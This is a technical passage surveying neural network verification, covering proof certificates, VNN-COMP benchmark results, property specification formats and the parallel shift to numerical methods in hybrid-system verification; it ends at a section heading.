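Isac and colleagues extended Marabou to produce proof certificates and knew of no earlier neural network verifier that did so. Each certificate is a tree with the same splits as the search. Each leaf contains a Farkas vector for its LP or identifies a variable whose bounds contradict each other.

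Simplex supplies the vectors with little extra work. Every row of the tableau is a weighted sum of the original equations, so Marabou only has to keep track of the weights. When a row leads to a contradiction, Marabou uses that row's weights as the certificate.

Derived bounds are harder to record. A search may tighten bounds many thousands of times, and most of those steps play no part in the final contradiction. Marabou therefore keeps only two vectors per variable, to justify its current lower and upper bounds. When it derives a tighter bound from a row, it combines the vectors of the bounds it used, so the new vector refers only to the original equations and the bounds fixed by the input and the splits. For an ACAS Xu network in the Reluplex encoding, with 305 equations and 610 variables apart from the auxiliary ones, the vectors contain about 370,000 numbers in total, however long the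 search lasts.

Some bounds do not follow from any equation. For example, z2 ≤ 2 implies r2 ≤ 2 because r2 is the ReLU of z2. Marabou stores such a step as a lemma, with a Farkas vector for the bound it started from and the name of the rule it applied. The checker accepts only rules on a fixed list.

A certificate for the query y ≥ 2.5 could consist of the lemma r2 ≤ 2 at the root, which follows from e2, and three leaves:

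| Leaf | Equations added up | Result | Largest value of the left-hand side |
|---|---|---|---|
| First inactive | e3 | r1 + r2 − y = 0 | 0 + 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| First active, second inactive | e1, e3, e4 | x1 + x2 + r2 − y = 0 | 1 + 1 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| Both active | e1 to e5 | 2·x1 − y = 0 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |

The checker confirms that the root matches the query, that each split covers both cases of a ReLU, that the lemma follows a permitted rule and that each leaf gives a negative number. It needs multiplication, addition and comparison, but no division or search.

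Isac and colleagues ran this on 45 ACAS Xu networks with four properties each. Marabou returned unsat on 113 of the 180 queries, and the proofs had over 1.46 million leaves in total. On average, writing the proofs increased the running time by 5.7%, and checking them took 66.5% less time than solving the queries.

The check failed on 77 leaves, about one in 19,000, and 97 of the 113 proofs passed completely. Isac and colleagues gave each failed leaf to cvc5, an SMT solver with sound arithmetic, which proved every one unsatisfiable in under 20 seconds. So the verdicts on these leaves were right, and only the recorded proofs were wrong. A fast solver with rounded arithmetic can handle most leaves, while a slow exact one repairs the few where rounding mattered. General SMT solvers were impractical for whole networks, but these leaves were much simpler.

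The 5.7% figure understates the overhead of producing proofs, because Isac and colleagues had to turn off the bound-tightening methods that did not yet support proof production. Marabou's preprocessing ran before proof production started, so checking the certificate would not reveal a bug in the preprocessing. In 2024, Wu and colleagues reported that proof production still worked with only some of Marabou's features.

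The proofs also take up space. If each leaf stores 305 64-bit numbers, one per original equation, 1.46 million leaves need about 3.6 GB, not counting lemmas or the equations that splits add. The algorithm in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* removes steps that the final contradictions do not depend on, which makes proofs 37% to 82% smaller and reduces checking time by 30% to 88%.

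### A checker verified in Imandra

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) note in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou. The checker is far simpler than the solver, but it is still a C++ program that could contain bugs or round a number the wrong way. Since verifiers are too complex to prove correct, Cordeiro and colleagues argue for proving the checker correct instead.

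In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) describe a checker for Marabou's certificates that they wrote and proved correct in Imandra, which is both a functional programming language and a theorem prover. They proved the variant of Farkas' lemma and used it to prove that a query has no solution whenever the checker accepts its certificate. Imandra computes with exact numbers, so the check involves no rounding.

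Exact checking is slower, and *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes an earlier version of the checker with modes that trade reliability for speed. Users of the verified checker must still trust other components, including Imandra and the program that translates the network into equations. The checker's result applies to the network computed with real numbers, so it does not account for rounding in the deployed network.

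### What bound propagation could record

Marabou's certificates come from the simplex algorithm, which the leading verifiers mostly don't use. But the Farkas vectors in those certificates are closely related to the multipliers in β-CROWN, because both are solutions of a dual LP. A verifier that propagates bounds therefore already computes the values needed for a certificate.

Take the leaf where the first ReLU is inactive and the second is still unstable. CROWN closes it with the bound 2, and the proof is a weighted sum of six facts:

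| Fact | Where it comes from | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| y = r1 + r2 | output layer | 1 |
| r1 = 0 | the split | 1 |
| r2 ≤ 0.5·z2 + 1 | upper line for −2 ≤ z2 ≤ 2 | 1 |
| z2 = x1 − x2 | first layer | 0.5 |
| x1 ≤ 1 | input region | 0.5 |
| −x2 ≤ 1 | input region | 0.5 |

The sum is y ≤ 2, which contradicts y ≥ 2.5. For this leaf, the verifier only has to record the split and the limits −2 and 2, because one backward pass reproduces the multipliers in the last column. In general, it would also record the slope of each lower line and the β of each split.

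The search may have needed 20 gradient steps to find good values, but the checker repeats the backward pass only once, in exact arithmetic. GPU rounding errors in the slopes and multipliers are harmless, because any slope from 0 to 1 and any β of at least 0 give a valid bound. In the earlier example with the output −ReLU(z2), if the GPU stops at β = 0.9999 instead of 1, the bound is 0.0002 instead of 0, which is valid and tight enough for most purposes.

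The upper line contains a division, u/(u − l), whose result may not be a binary fraction. A verifier can avoid this by storing a rounded line, s·z + t. The checker only has to test that this line is at least 0 at z = l and at least u at z = u. Because the ReLU is convex, a line that passes both tests lies on or above it between those points. All the numbers are then binary fractions, which the checker can multiply and add exactly, although they get longer with each layer.

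The limits l and u need a proof too, since a wrong limit makes the upper line invalid. Each limit requires its own backward pass, but β-CROWN computes most of them once, at the start, and reuses them in every case. One list of proven limits could therefore serve nearly all the leaves.

This scheme could also cover some other parts of α,β-CROWN. Clip-and-Verify uses a linear bound to remove part of the input region, so the certificate could include that bound as a lemma. A BICCOS cut comes from a case that the search has closed, and the proof of that case also proves the cut. Cuts from an external mixed-integer solver come without such a proof, so the verifier would have to omit them or prove them separately.

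None of the 13 tool descriptions in the 2026 competition report mentions writing certificates of this kind. Nothing in the mathematics of bound propagation prevents it, so the obstacles seem to be the engineering work and the lack of any reward for doing it.

### Recording only the splits

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, the developers of NeuralSAT, chose a format that leaves out multipliers altogether. In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, they observe that most leading verifiers split on ReLUs until every case closes. The list of closed cases is then enough to reconstruct the proof. They call it an activation pattern tree proof (APTP). For the two-ReLU example, it would consist of three lines:

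- first inactive
- first active, second inactive
- first active, second active

The proof file omits the weights, which the checker reads from the network. The format doesn't depend on whether a verifier proved a case with CROWN, cutting planes or a linear program, so different tools can use it. Duong and colleagues added it to α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou.

Their checker, APTPchecker, first confirms that the cases cover every activation pattern. It then writes each case as a mixed-integer program, using the encoding of Tjeng and colleagues, and uses Gurobi to check whether a solution exists. It can check cases in parallel, and it can skip a group of cases if it first finds that their shared parent has no solution.

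Duong and colleagues tested APTPchecker on 400 problems from 16 networks with up to 3,920 neurons. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved between 337 and 400 of the problems, depending on configuration, and APTPchecker certified 93.7% of one verifier's proofs and 99.4% of the other's. A proof it fails to certify may still be correct. On 54 problems that Marabou had also verified, APTPchecker's slowest check took 38 seconds, compared with 785 seconds for Marabou's own checker.

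The trees were small, averaging 95 leaves for NeuralSAT and 230 for α,β-CROWN, compared with nearly 13,000 for Marabou's ACAS Xu proofs. NeuralSAT's leaves were harder to check, because fewer splits leave more ReLUs unstable, and the checker may then have to do part of the search by using Gurobi to split them.

APTPchecker has about 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT. Duong and colleagues also examined its core algorithm with CrossHair, a tool that explores program paths up to a limited depth. But the checker calls Gurobi, a large closed-source solver that uses floating-point arithmetic. The researchers assume that the solver is right when they argue that the checker is correct, and they suggest running several solvers as a safeguard. This gives a weaker guarantee than checking a Farkas vector in Imandra. APTPchecker does catch bugs in the verifier's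 own bounding code, and the competition's penalties suggest that such bugs cause errors in practice.

### The cost of large proofs

The proof for a hard query can have far more leaves than those in Duong and colleagues' examples. On the Base network, β-CROWN with BaBSR splits examined about 510,000 cases per property on average, so a full proof would have roughly 250,000 leaves. The LP-based search took 2.3 seconds per case on that network, and solving every leaf again at that rate would take nearly a week on one processor core. The leaves are independent, so many cores can check them at once, and closing parent cases may shorten the work considerably. But checking this way still requires an LP solver, which bound propagation had made unnecessary.

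Storing the multipliers would avoid that but make the files larger. If 1,000 ReLUs are unstable and each slope takes 4 bytes, a leaf needs 4 KB and the full proof about 1 GB. That is manageable for one query but awkward for a benchmark with hundreds.

GPU rounding causes problems only in leaves that closed by a tiny margin. If the GPU rounded a bound of 2.50000001 down to 2.5, the exact check fails, and the verifier has to tune the multipliers further or split that leaf again. The Marabou experiment suggests that few leaves would need this, but Marabou uses 64-bit arithmetic, and a 32-bit search may produce more such leaves.

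In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), Elboher, Isac and colleagues try to reduce the number of splits in the proof instead. They note that storing a complete proof can take a lot of memory even for a small network. They propose proving the property for a smaller, abstract network and separately proving that the abstract network covers everything the original can do. In the two-ReLU example, the function x1 + 1 could serve as the abstract network. Proving that it is at most 2 takes one line, but nearly all the difficulty lies in proving that r1 + r2 never exceeds x1 + 1. Whether the method saves anything on a real network depends on how short that second proof is. The work is still preliminary and offers no measurements comparable to those for Marabou or APTP.

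### Certificates in the competition

Ladner and colleagues name mandatory unsat proofs as a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP. Under such a rule, SobolBox would lose credit for its 204 unsat results, whether or not they are correct, because it has no proofs to submit. The rule would also settle whether ACT proved the 77 properties of vision Transformers that it reported as proven and α,β-CROWN did not.

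The existing formats would not be enough for that. APTPchecker supports feedforward and convolutional networks with ReLUs, but a Transformer also contains products and the softmax function, for which a checker would need a list of permitted linear bounds. Many tools also split the input region on small networks, so a common format would have to allow such splits. The organizers would have to limit proof size and checking time, and a tool could lose points for a correct verdict because its proof took too long to check.

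## Which properties can be stated and verified

A certificate proves only the property that someone has specified. SMT solvers can express a much wider range of properties than the leading verifiers. The move to numerical optimization still caused a smaller practical loss than this difference suggests, because SMT solvers could not decide many of the network properties they could express.

### What each language can express

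In SMT-LIB, an engineer can nest "and", "or" and "not" to any depth and use the quantifiers "for every" and "there exists". A formula can also describe several networks and mix real numbers with integers or floating-point numbers.

Reluplex accepted much less. It searches for one solution to a conjunction of linear constraints and ReLU pairs, so an engineer had to submit a disjunction one case at a time. Marabou can also split on a disjunction, as it does on a ReLU. Both solvers treat every neuron as a variable, so a linear constraint can link inputs, hidden neurons and outputs, and one query can contain two copies of a network. In a description that Brix and colleagues reproduce, Marabou's developers say that users can define any linear property over the network.

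VNN-LIB 1.0 borrows the syntax of SMT-LIB but has names only for the inputs and outputs of a single network. Under VNN-COMP's rules, a specification describes the counterexamples as a disjunction of conjunctions, which can cover several input boxes and several kinds of wrong output. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) points out that version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so different solvers accepted incompatible variants. This may explain why descriptions of version 1.0 disagree. Ladner and colleagues say it lacked linear arithmetic constraints, while Roy and colleagues write that both versions have the same arithmetic operations.

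| | SMT-LIB | Reluplex and Marabou | VNN-LIB 1.0 in VNN-COMP | VNN-LIB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean structure | any | conjunctions; Marabou also splits on disjunctions | disjunction of conjunctions | any nesting of "and" and "or" |
| Quantifiers | any | one "there exists" | one "there exists" | one "there exists" |
| Several networks or copies | yes | yes | only if merged into one file | yes |
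| Hidden neurons | yes | yes | no | yes |

### How much the narrow format cost

Quantifiers and mixed theories were of little use for verifying networks, even when SMT solvers were the standard tools. In the Reluplex experiments, general SMT solvers failed on most of the ACAS Xu queries, even though those queries used neither.

The 2026 competition gives a rough measure of the need for a richer format. Of its 3,618 instances, 3,418 came with a VNN-LIB 1.0 specification, and 200, or 5.5%, needed version 2.0. In another 129 instances, the proposers had moved part of the property into the network because the format could not express it:

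- **LinearizeNN** (60 instances) compares a controller's output with a linear function of its inputs. Its proposers added a connection that carries the inputs to the output, followed by a linear layer that computes the comparison.
- **ml4acopf** (69 instances) checks whether a network's predictions for a power grid obey physical constraints that contain sines and cosines. The network itself computes how far each constraint is violated. VNN-LIB 2.0 would not remove the need for this, since its arithmetic consists of addition, subtraction and multiplication.

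Together these make up about 9% of the instances. The true need is probably greater, because people design benchmarks around what the format allows. NN4Sys, for example, includes learned database indexes, which were originally designed as a tree of networks in which one network's prediction selects the next. The benchmark's proposers found this structure inconvenient or impossible to verify, so they trained a single larger network instead. A proof about that network does not cover the original design.

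Building a property into a network can also express conditions that are hard to write as a formula. Marabou's developers proposed a benchmark in which a generative network shears a handwritten digit and passes it to a classifier. The inputs to the combined network control the distortion, so simple bounds on those inputs describe a complicated set of images.

### How bound propagation encodes a property

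CROWN can bound any linear function of a network's outputs, so a linear condition can be added to the network as a final layer. If the two-ReLU network had outputs r1 and r2 and the property were r1 + r2 ≤ 2.5, bounding each output separately would give an upper bound of 4 on the sum. Adding a layer that computes the sum lets CROWN reach its usual bound of 3.

For robustness, the final layer has one row for each wrong class, which computes that class's score minus the correct class's score. The verifier can bound these differences together in a batch or run once for each. A classifier with 200 classes needs 199 rows, which is manageable.

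One case may also require several conditions to hold at once. Suppose a counterexample needs both r1 ≥ 1.6 and r2 ≥ 1.6. Each condition can hold alone, since r1 reaches 2 at (1, 1) and r2 reaches 2 at (1, −1). Together they imply r1 + r2 ≥ 3.2, but CROWN's upper bound on the sum is 3, so no counterexample exists. To find this proof, the verifier has to give each condition a nonnegative multiplier and bound the weighted sum.

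Alternatively, a verifier can express the Boolean structure with extra ReLUs:

- max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)
- min(a, b) = b − ReLU(b − a)

If a and b are the margins by which two conditions hold, at least one condition holds when max(a, b) ≥ 0, and both hold when min(a, b) ≥ 0. Any nested combination of conditions can then be expressed as the single output of a larger network. Agate likewise combines the network and its specification into one model.

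Constraints that link several inputs are harder to handle because CROWN's last step maximizes over a box. If the inputs of the two-ReLU network must also satisfy x1 + x2 ≤ 0.5, the true maximum of r1 is 0.5. But the smallest box containing the allowed inputs is still the whole square, so maximizing over that box leaves the bound at 2.

A multiplier works better, as it does for split constraints. Adding μ(0.5 − x1 − x2) to z1, with μ = 1, shows that z1 is at most 0.5. The ReLU's upper line then becomes 0.2·z1 + 0.4, so its output is at most 0.5, which is the exact maximum.

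### Where the number of cases explodes

Writing a property as a disjunction of conjunctions can make it exponentially longer. If a counterexample has to meet k conditions and there are m ways to meet each, the expanded form has m^k cases.

The YOLO benchmark uses a small object detector that predicts five bounding boxes for each cell of a 13-by-13 grid. The property holds if at least one box still detects the object, so a counterexample has to make every box fail. The detector outputs 25 numbers per box, enough for four coordinates, a confidence value and the scores of 20 classes. Suppose a box fails if its confidence is too low or if any of the 19 wrong classes scores at least as high as the right one. Each box can then fail in 20 ways, which gives 20^5 = 3.2 million cases for the five boxes of a single cell.

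With minima and maxima, the same condition needs only 99 extra ReLUs. Each of the five boxes uses 19 to find its smallest margin, and four more find the best box. The combinations still exist, but the verifier only has to split where its bounds don't settle a choice. An SMT solver also avoids listing all the cases in advance, since it chooses among them during the search.

### Comparing two copies of a network

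Some properties compare a network's outputs on two inputs, which can be treated as inputs to two copies of the network. Bounding the copies separately discards the relationship between them. For example, bound propagation can show that the output of the two-ReLU network lies between 0 and 3 on the input square. These bounds show only that the difference between the two copies' outputs lies in [−3, 3], even when both copies receive the same input and the difference is always 0.

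A *product network* contains both copies and outputs y′ − y. Let δ be the difference between the inputs, so that x′ = x + δ, with both inputs in the square. Using CROWN's upper lines for y′ and lower lines of slope 0.5 for y gives

y′ − y ≤ (x1′ + 2) − x1 = δ1 + 2.

This bound is 2 even when the inputs are equal (δ1 = 0). The inputs cancel, but CROWN relaxes each ReLU separately, so it allows a ReLU in one copy to output more than the same ReLU in the other.

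A *relational bound* constrains each pair of twins directly. If their inputs differ by d = z′ − z, their outputs satisfy

r′ − r ≤ ReLU(d).

When the input rises by d, the output rises by at most d, and when the input falls, the output cannot rise. If each coordinate of δ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, then d lies between −0.2 and 0.2 for both pairs. Each pair therefore contributes at most 0.2, for a total of 0.4. Replacing ReLU(d) with its upper line, 0.5d + 0.1, gives a tighter result:

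y′ − y ≤ 0.5(d1 + d2) + 0.2 = δ1 + 0.2 ≤ 0.3.

| Method | Upper bound on equal inputs | Upper bound if inputs differ by at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds | 3 | 3 |
| Product network, ReLUs relaxed separately | 2 | 2.1 |
| Relational intervals | 0 | 0.4 |
| Relational lines | 0 | 0.3 |
| True maximum | 0 | 0.2 |

Case splitting can also tighten the bound for a product network, but a product network has twice as many ReLUs to split. Reluplex could encode two-copy properties from the start, but it proved global robustness only for small networks. Verifying larger ones also required bounds that used the relationship between the two copies.

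### VNN-LIB 2.0

To state a property involving two copies of a network in VNN-LIB 1.0, a user had to merge the copies into one file in ONNX, the standard format for exchanging networks. Roy and colleagues object that merging prevents solvers from sharing bounds between the copies. The merged file also differs from the one the user deploys.

A VNN-LIB 2.0 query declares one or more networks, each with any number of inputs and outputs, and then lists the assertions that a counterexample must satisfy. The assertions can refer to hidden neurons and can multiply variables together. Two optional declarations describe how networks are related:

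- `equal-to` means that two declarations refer to the same network file.
- `isomorphic-to` means that two networks have the same structure but may have different weights, for example before and after retraining.

Roy and colleagues expect solvers to become drastically more efficient by transferring bounds between related networks, but they report no measurements.

Every variable also has a numeric type. A query with the type `float32` concerns the network as computed in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. The type `real` lets the solver treat the network as a function over the real numbers, though the verdict may then be wrong for the deployed program. Most existing verifiers already analyse the real-valued function, so the new type documents their assumption but does not make their verdicts more reliable.

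ONNX has no formal semantics and keeps changing, so Roy and colleagues define VNN-LIB relative to a *network theory*, an abstract interface that lists what a model format must specify, including what each network computes. They formalized the standard in the proof assistant Agda to check that it is consistent. But the exact meaning of a `float32` query still depends on someone supplying a precise definition of the ONNX operations.

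Solvers do not have to support all of VNN-LIB 2.0. A tool can report which features it accepts, so its developers can add support for multiple networks or nonlinear arithmetic later. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 tools handled most VNN-LIB 2.0 specifications and fell back to version 1.0 when a specification contained a construct they did not recognize.

### Results on the new benchmarks

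Four benchmarks in the 2026 extended track existed only in VNN-LIB 2.0. Each had 50 instances, with about 100 seconds per instance. The table gives the numbers of credited unsat and sat verdicts, in that order.

| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | CORA | NNV | n2v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear adaptive cruise control | 34, 16 | 32, 17 | 32, 17 | – | 18, 1 | 23, 16 |
| Isomorphic ACAS Xu | 46, 4 | 34, 4 | 40, 0 | 28, 4 | – | – |
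| Monotonic ACAS Xu | 0, 50 | 0, 50 | 0, 50 | 0, 47 | 0, 50 | – |
| Smart Turn multimodal | 0, 50 | 0, 50 | – | – | – | – |

α,β-CROWN received credit for all 200 instances, and Vibecheck for 187. But every instance of the last two benchmarks had a counterexample, so half of the 200 instances tested only the search for counterexamples and not the ability to prove anything.

The isomorphic benchmark separates the tools best. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 instances, while PyRAT solved 40, in each case by proving the property. PyRAT's developers say it can handle properties that link several inputs or networks because its zonotopes preserve relations between variables. Vibecheck came close to α,β-CROWN in the regular track but proved 12 fewer properties on this benchmark.

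In the cruise control results, at least one instance was credited with both a proof and a counterexample. α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, and Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples, but there are only 50 instances. No tool received a penalty. This could be because the competition awards points for borderline counterexamples without counting them as refuting a proof.

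These results include no SMT-style solver, because Marabou did not compete and NeuralSAT entered only the regular track. The results therefore show that numerical verifiers can handle the new kinds of property, but not whether a logical solver would do better. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received descriptions of the four benchmarks, so the benchmarks' names are the main clue to what they test.

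### Monotonicity

A network is increasing in an input if raising that input, with the others fixed, never lowers the output. The two-ReLU network is increasing in x1, because both ReLU inputs rise with x1. It is not increasing in x2, since y falls from 1 at (0, −1) to 0 at (0, 0).

The 50 counterexamples on monotonic ACAS Xu provide little evidence of how well verifiers can prove monotonicity. A trained network whose output rises overall still violates monotonicity if the output dips slightly anywhere in the region, and an attack only has to find one such dip.

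Other benchmarks show that proofs are possible. NN4Sys includes properties that require the larger of two inputs to produce the larger output, as well as limits on prediction errors. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 instances in the benchmark, and PyRAT proved 163. Monotonicity around one fixed point is easier to verify, because the output there is a known number and the query needs only one copy of the network. A benchmark from Collins Aerospace includes properties of this kind for a network that estimates the remaining life of aircraft components. Seven tools solved all 62 of its instances, which also cover robustness and required output ranges.

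Bounding the derivative can also prove monotonicity, using only a single copy of the network. In the two-ReLU network, the derivative with respect to x1 is the number of active ReLUs wherever it exists, so it is never negative. VNN-LIB 2.0 cannot refer to derivatives, but Roy and colleagues report a proposal to add them.

### Equivalence

Equivalence properties limit how far the outputs of two networks may differ on the same input. An engineer can use them to check whether compressing or retraining a network has barely changed its behaviour.

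Suppose compression changes the weight of r1 in the two-ReLU network from 1 to 1.01. The outputs then differ by 0.01·r1, which is at most 0.02. Bounding each network's output separately only shows that the difference is at most 3.02. ReluDiff, which Paulsen and colleagues published in 2020, gets a tighter bound by bounding the difference between corresponding neurons layer by layer.

The 46 proofs on isomorphic ACAS Xu suggest that comparing two small networks with matching structures is now practical. If the structures differ, the neurons have no obvious pairing, and a verifier may have to use the looser product network.

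### Global robustness

If global robustness requires every pair of nearby inputs to receive the same label, almost no useful classifier can satisfy it, because two inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close. A usable property must therefore allow small changes in the scores or apply only where the classifier is confident. Athavale and colleagues studied the confidence-based option in 2024.

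Global robustness must be verified over the whole input domain, so most ReLUs are likely to be unstable in both copies of the network. Relational bounds limit the difference between the copies, but they loosen from layer to layer. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe tests global robustness. Although a format can now express the property directly, verifying it remains practical mainly for small networks.

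### Quantifier alternation

The property "for every state there is a safe action" contains a "for every" followed by a "there exists". A counterexample is a state in which every action is unsafe. A VNN-LIB query can express a search for a state, but it cannot express the condition that every action is unsafe.

If there are only a few actions, the engineer can list them. For the five ACAS Xu advisories, "there is a safe one" becomes a disjunction of five conditions, or a maximum over five margins. If the choices are continuous, the engineer can sometimes supply a rule that makes the choice. For example, take the claim that for every x2 there is an x1 that makes the output of the two-ReLU network at least 2. The rule x1 = 1 reduces it to

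ReLU(1 + x2) + ReLU(1 − x2) ≥ 2.

Both ReLUs are active for every x2 between −1 and 1, so the left-hand side is exactly 2. But if a rule fails, the claim may still be true, because another might work.

Linear real arithmetic with quantifiers is decidable, so an SMT solver can in principle decide such formulas even without a rule. Giving them up reduces expressive power, but general solvers already struggled with ACAS Xu queries that had no quantifier alternation.

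### Discrete inputs

A bound-propagation verifier can treat a discrete input, such as yes or no, as continuous. Any proof it finds also covers the discrete values, but a counterexample may lie between them. Suppose x1 and x2 can each be only −1 or 1. The output of the two-ReLU network is then 0 or 2, so it never equals 1. If both inputs can take any value from −1 to 1, the output equals 1 at (0.5, 0). The verifier can remove this spurious counterexample by checking x1 = −1 and x1 = 1 separately.

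A mixed-integer solver can treat discrete inputs as integer variables. SAT-ReLU instead adds a second output to the network that is positive unless every input is 0 or 1, and the specification requires that output to be at most 0. Four tools solved the whole benchmark, but PyRAT proved only 39 of the 50 unsatisfiable formulas, and NNV and n2v proved none. Verifiers can therefore handle discrete inputs, but the result depends heavily on how well they split cases.

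### Vehicle and the case for better languages

VNN-LIB refers to numbered elements of an array, such as `X[0,2]`, whose values are often scaled physical quantities. Vehicle, a specification language by Matthew Daggitt and colleagues, lets engineers write properties in the units of the original problem, such as metres and degrees. Its compiler translates these properties into queries for a verifier. The compiler can also turn a specification into a training objective, or export a verified property to a theorem prover for use in a proof about a larger system.

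*VNN-LIB 2.0* names Vehicle among the higher-level tools that a common query format should serve. Unless that format has precise semantics, nobody can prove that such a tool preserves the meaning of a specification when compiling it into a query. If the query is wrong, even a correct proof of it gives false assurance about the original property.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* argues that researchers have concentrated on efficient algorithms and neglected support of this kind. The 2026 results partly confirm this. Once a format could express the 200 new instances, α,β-CROWN could handle all of them, so the language had been at least part of the obstacle for these properties. A better language also makes global robustness and properties with continuous quantifier alternation easier to state, but verifiers still need better algorithms to check them.

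## The same shift in hybrid-system and control verification

A network like those in ACAS Xu only gives advice, so whether two aircraft stay apart also depends on how they move afterwards. Hybrid-system verification, a neighbouring branch of formal methods, studies that motion. Researchers in that field also began with logic and exact arithmetic, and many of their tools now compute numerical bounds.

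A hybrid system combines continuous change with discrete switches. For example, a thermostat switches a heater on and off, and the room's temperature follows one differential equation while the heater is on and another while it is off. The usual question, called reachability, is whether the system can get from an allowed starting state to an unsafe one.

### Exact methods and their limits

Henzinger, Kopke, Puri and Varaiya showed in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (1995) that exact answers are possible only for a narrow class of hybrid systems. In this class, each variable's rate of change must stay between two constants, and any switch that changes those constants must also reset the variable. Without the reset, no algorithm can settle every case, because the variables can simulate the memory of a general-purpose computer. Neural network verification is easier, since a ReLU network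 has finitely many activation patterns.

HyTech, a tool from the mid-1990s, computed reachable sets exactly as polyhedra, though the computation might never finish. It required each variable's rate of change to stay between constant limits. For example, if a room cools by one to two degrees per minute, the possible pairs of time and temperature form a wedge with straight sides. But if the room cools in proportion to how much warmer it is than the outside, the edges are exponential curves, which no finite list of linear inequalities can describe exactly.

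The theorem prover KeYmaera X avoids computing the reachable set. Take the system x′ = y − x, y′ = −x − y, where a prime marks a rate of change. The rate of change of x² + y² is

2x(y − x) + 2y(−x − y) = −2(x² + y²),

which is never positive. A state that starts in the disc x² + y² ≤ 1 therefore stays there forever, and the proof never solves the differential equations. KeYmaera X checks each step of such an argument with a core of roughly 1,700 lines of code. For harder systems, a person often has to supply the quantity to examine.

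### Enclosures and barrier certificates

Numerical tools compute a set that contains every reachable state and possibly some others. As with a relaxation of a neural network, the system is safe if this set does not overlap the unsafe region, but an overlap may contain only unreachable states.

The shape a tool uses to represent sets of states greatly affects its precision. Suppose a system rotates every state by 45 degrees per step and a tool stores only upright boxes. After one step, a square of half-width 1 needs a box of half-width 1.41 to contain it. After eight steps, every state is back where it started, but the box has grown to half-width 16. Zonotopes avoid this growth because they can represent the rotated square exactly.

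SpaceEx (2011) encloses the reachable sets of systems with piecewise linear dynamics, with reported results for systems with more than 100 variables. Flow* (2013) handles nonlinear dynamics with Taylor models, which consist of a polynomial and an interval that covers its error. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, offers several kinds of set, including zonotopes.

Prajna and Jadbabaie proposed an alternative in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2004). A barrier certificate is a function that is at most 0 on the starting states, is positive on the unsafe states, and never increases as the system moves. In the example above, x² + y² − 1 is a certificate if the system starts inside the disc and the unsafe states have x ≥ 2. The proof has the same form as in KeYmaera X, but an optimizer finds the function.

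The optimizer looks for polynomials whose required signs can be proved by writing them as sums of squares, which are never negative. A polynomial p is a sum of squares if p = zᵀQz, where z is a vector of simple terms such as 1, x and x², and Q is a positive semidefinite matrix, meaning that vᵀQv is never negative for any vector v. Semidefinite programming can search for Q, but solvers normally use floating-point arithmetic.

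### Two answers to rounding errors

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, define the solver's verdict to allow for numerical error. The user chooses a positive number δ, and the solver reports either that the formula has no solution or that a version with its constraints relaxed by up to δ has one.

For example, no x satisfies x² + 0.001 ≤ 0. With δ = 0.01, the weakened constraint is x² + 0.001 ≤ 0.01, which x = 0 satisfies, so the solver may return either verdict. With δ = 0.0001, the weakened constraint has no solution, and the solver must return unsat. Allowing both verdicts in cases like the first makes the problem decidable on bounded regions, even when the constraints contain sines and exponentials. An unsat verdict is always correct, though a reported solution may be spurious.

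dReal, the SMT solver built on this idea, combines a logical search with interval arithmetic. It discards parts of the region that cannot contain a solution and splits the rest, much as a network verifier splits inputs. Its developers had therefore moved numerical computation inside the SMT architecture years before Reluplex. According to *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014), dReal also writes logical proofs that an interactive theorem prover can check.

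The other answer is to search numerically and check the result exactly. Peyrl and Parrilo did this for sums of squares in *Computing Sum of Squares Decompositions with Rational Coefficients* (2008). They rounded the solver's matrix to fractions, adjusted it so that it reproduced the polynomial exactly, and checked in exact arithmetic that it was still positive semidefinite.

Take p = x⁴ + x² + 1. A solver might return 0.2500001 for a matrix entry that can be 1/4. Rounding gives

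x⁴ + x² + 1 = (x² + 1/4)² + x²/2 + 15/16,

which anyone can confirm by multiplying out. The method works when Q has some room to spare. If the polynomial touches 0, there may be none, and a small rounding error can make the matrix invalid. Marabou's certificates apply the same principle to networks.

An exact check can matter in practice. In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) compared their method with sum-of-squares optimization on several control problems. The sum-of-squares function passed a complete check by the constraint solver only for an inverted pendulum. Rounding may not explain all the failures, because the sum-of-squares method also approximates the dynamics with polynomials.

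### Lyapunov functions, first with dReal

A Lyapunov function V proves that a system settles at a target state, because V is 0 there, positive elsewhere and decreasing as the system moves. Chang and colleagues trained a network with two layers of hyperbolic tangents to serve as V, along with a controller that was almost always linear. dReal searched for a state that violated the conditions on V, and they added any state it found to the training data. The loop ended when dReal returned unsat. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) describes a similar loop, in which the verifier also returns extra points around each counterexample to keep training from overfitting to a single one.

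dReal's limits were soon apparent. For the two harder systems of the four that they timed, Chang and colleagues slightly relaxed the conditions after training so that dReal would not run into numerical problems. They also excluded the states with x1² + x2² + … < ε, where V and its rate of change are both close to 0. With ε = 0.01 this is a ball of radius 0.1, which is not negligible for the two-link robot, whose verified region has a radius of only 0.5. In *Neural Lyapunov Control for Nonlinear Systems with Unstructured Uncertainties* (2023), a limit on the number of parameters in dReal restricted the check to a simplified setting.

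### The move to α,β-CROWN

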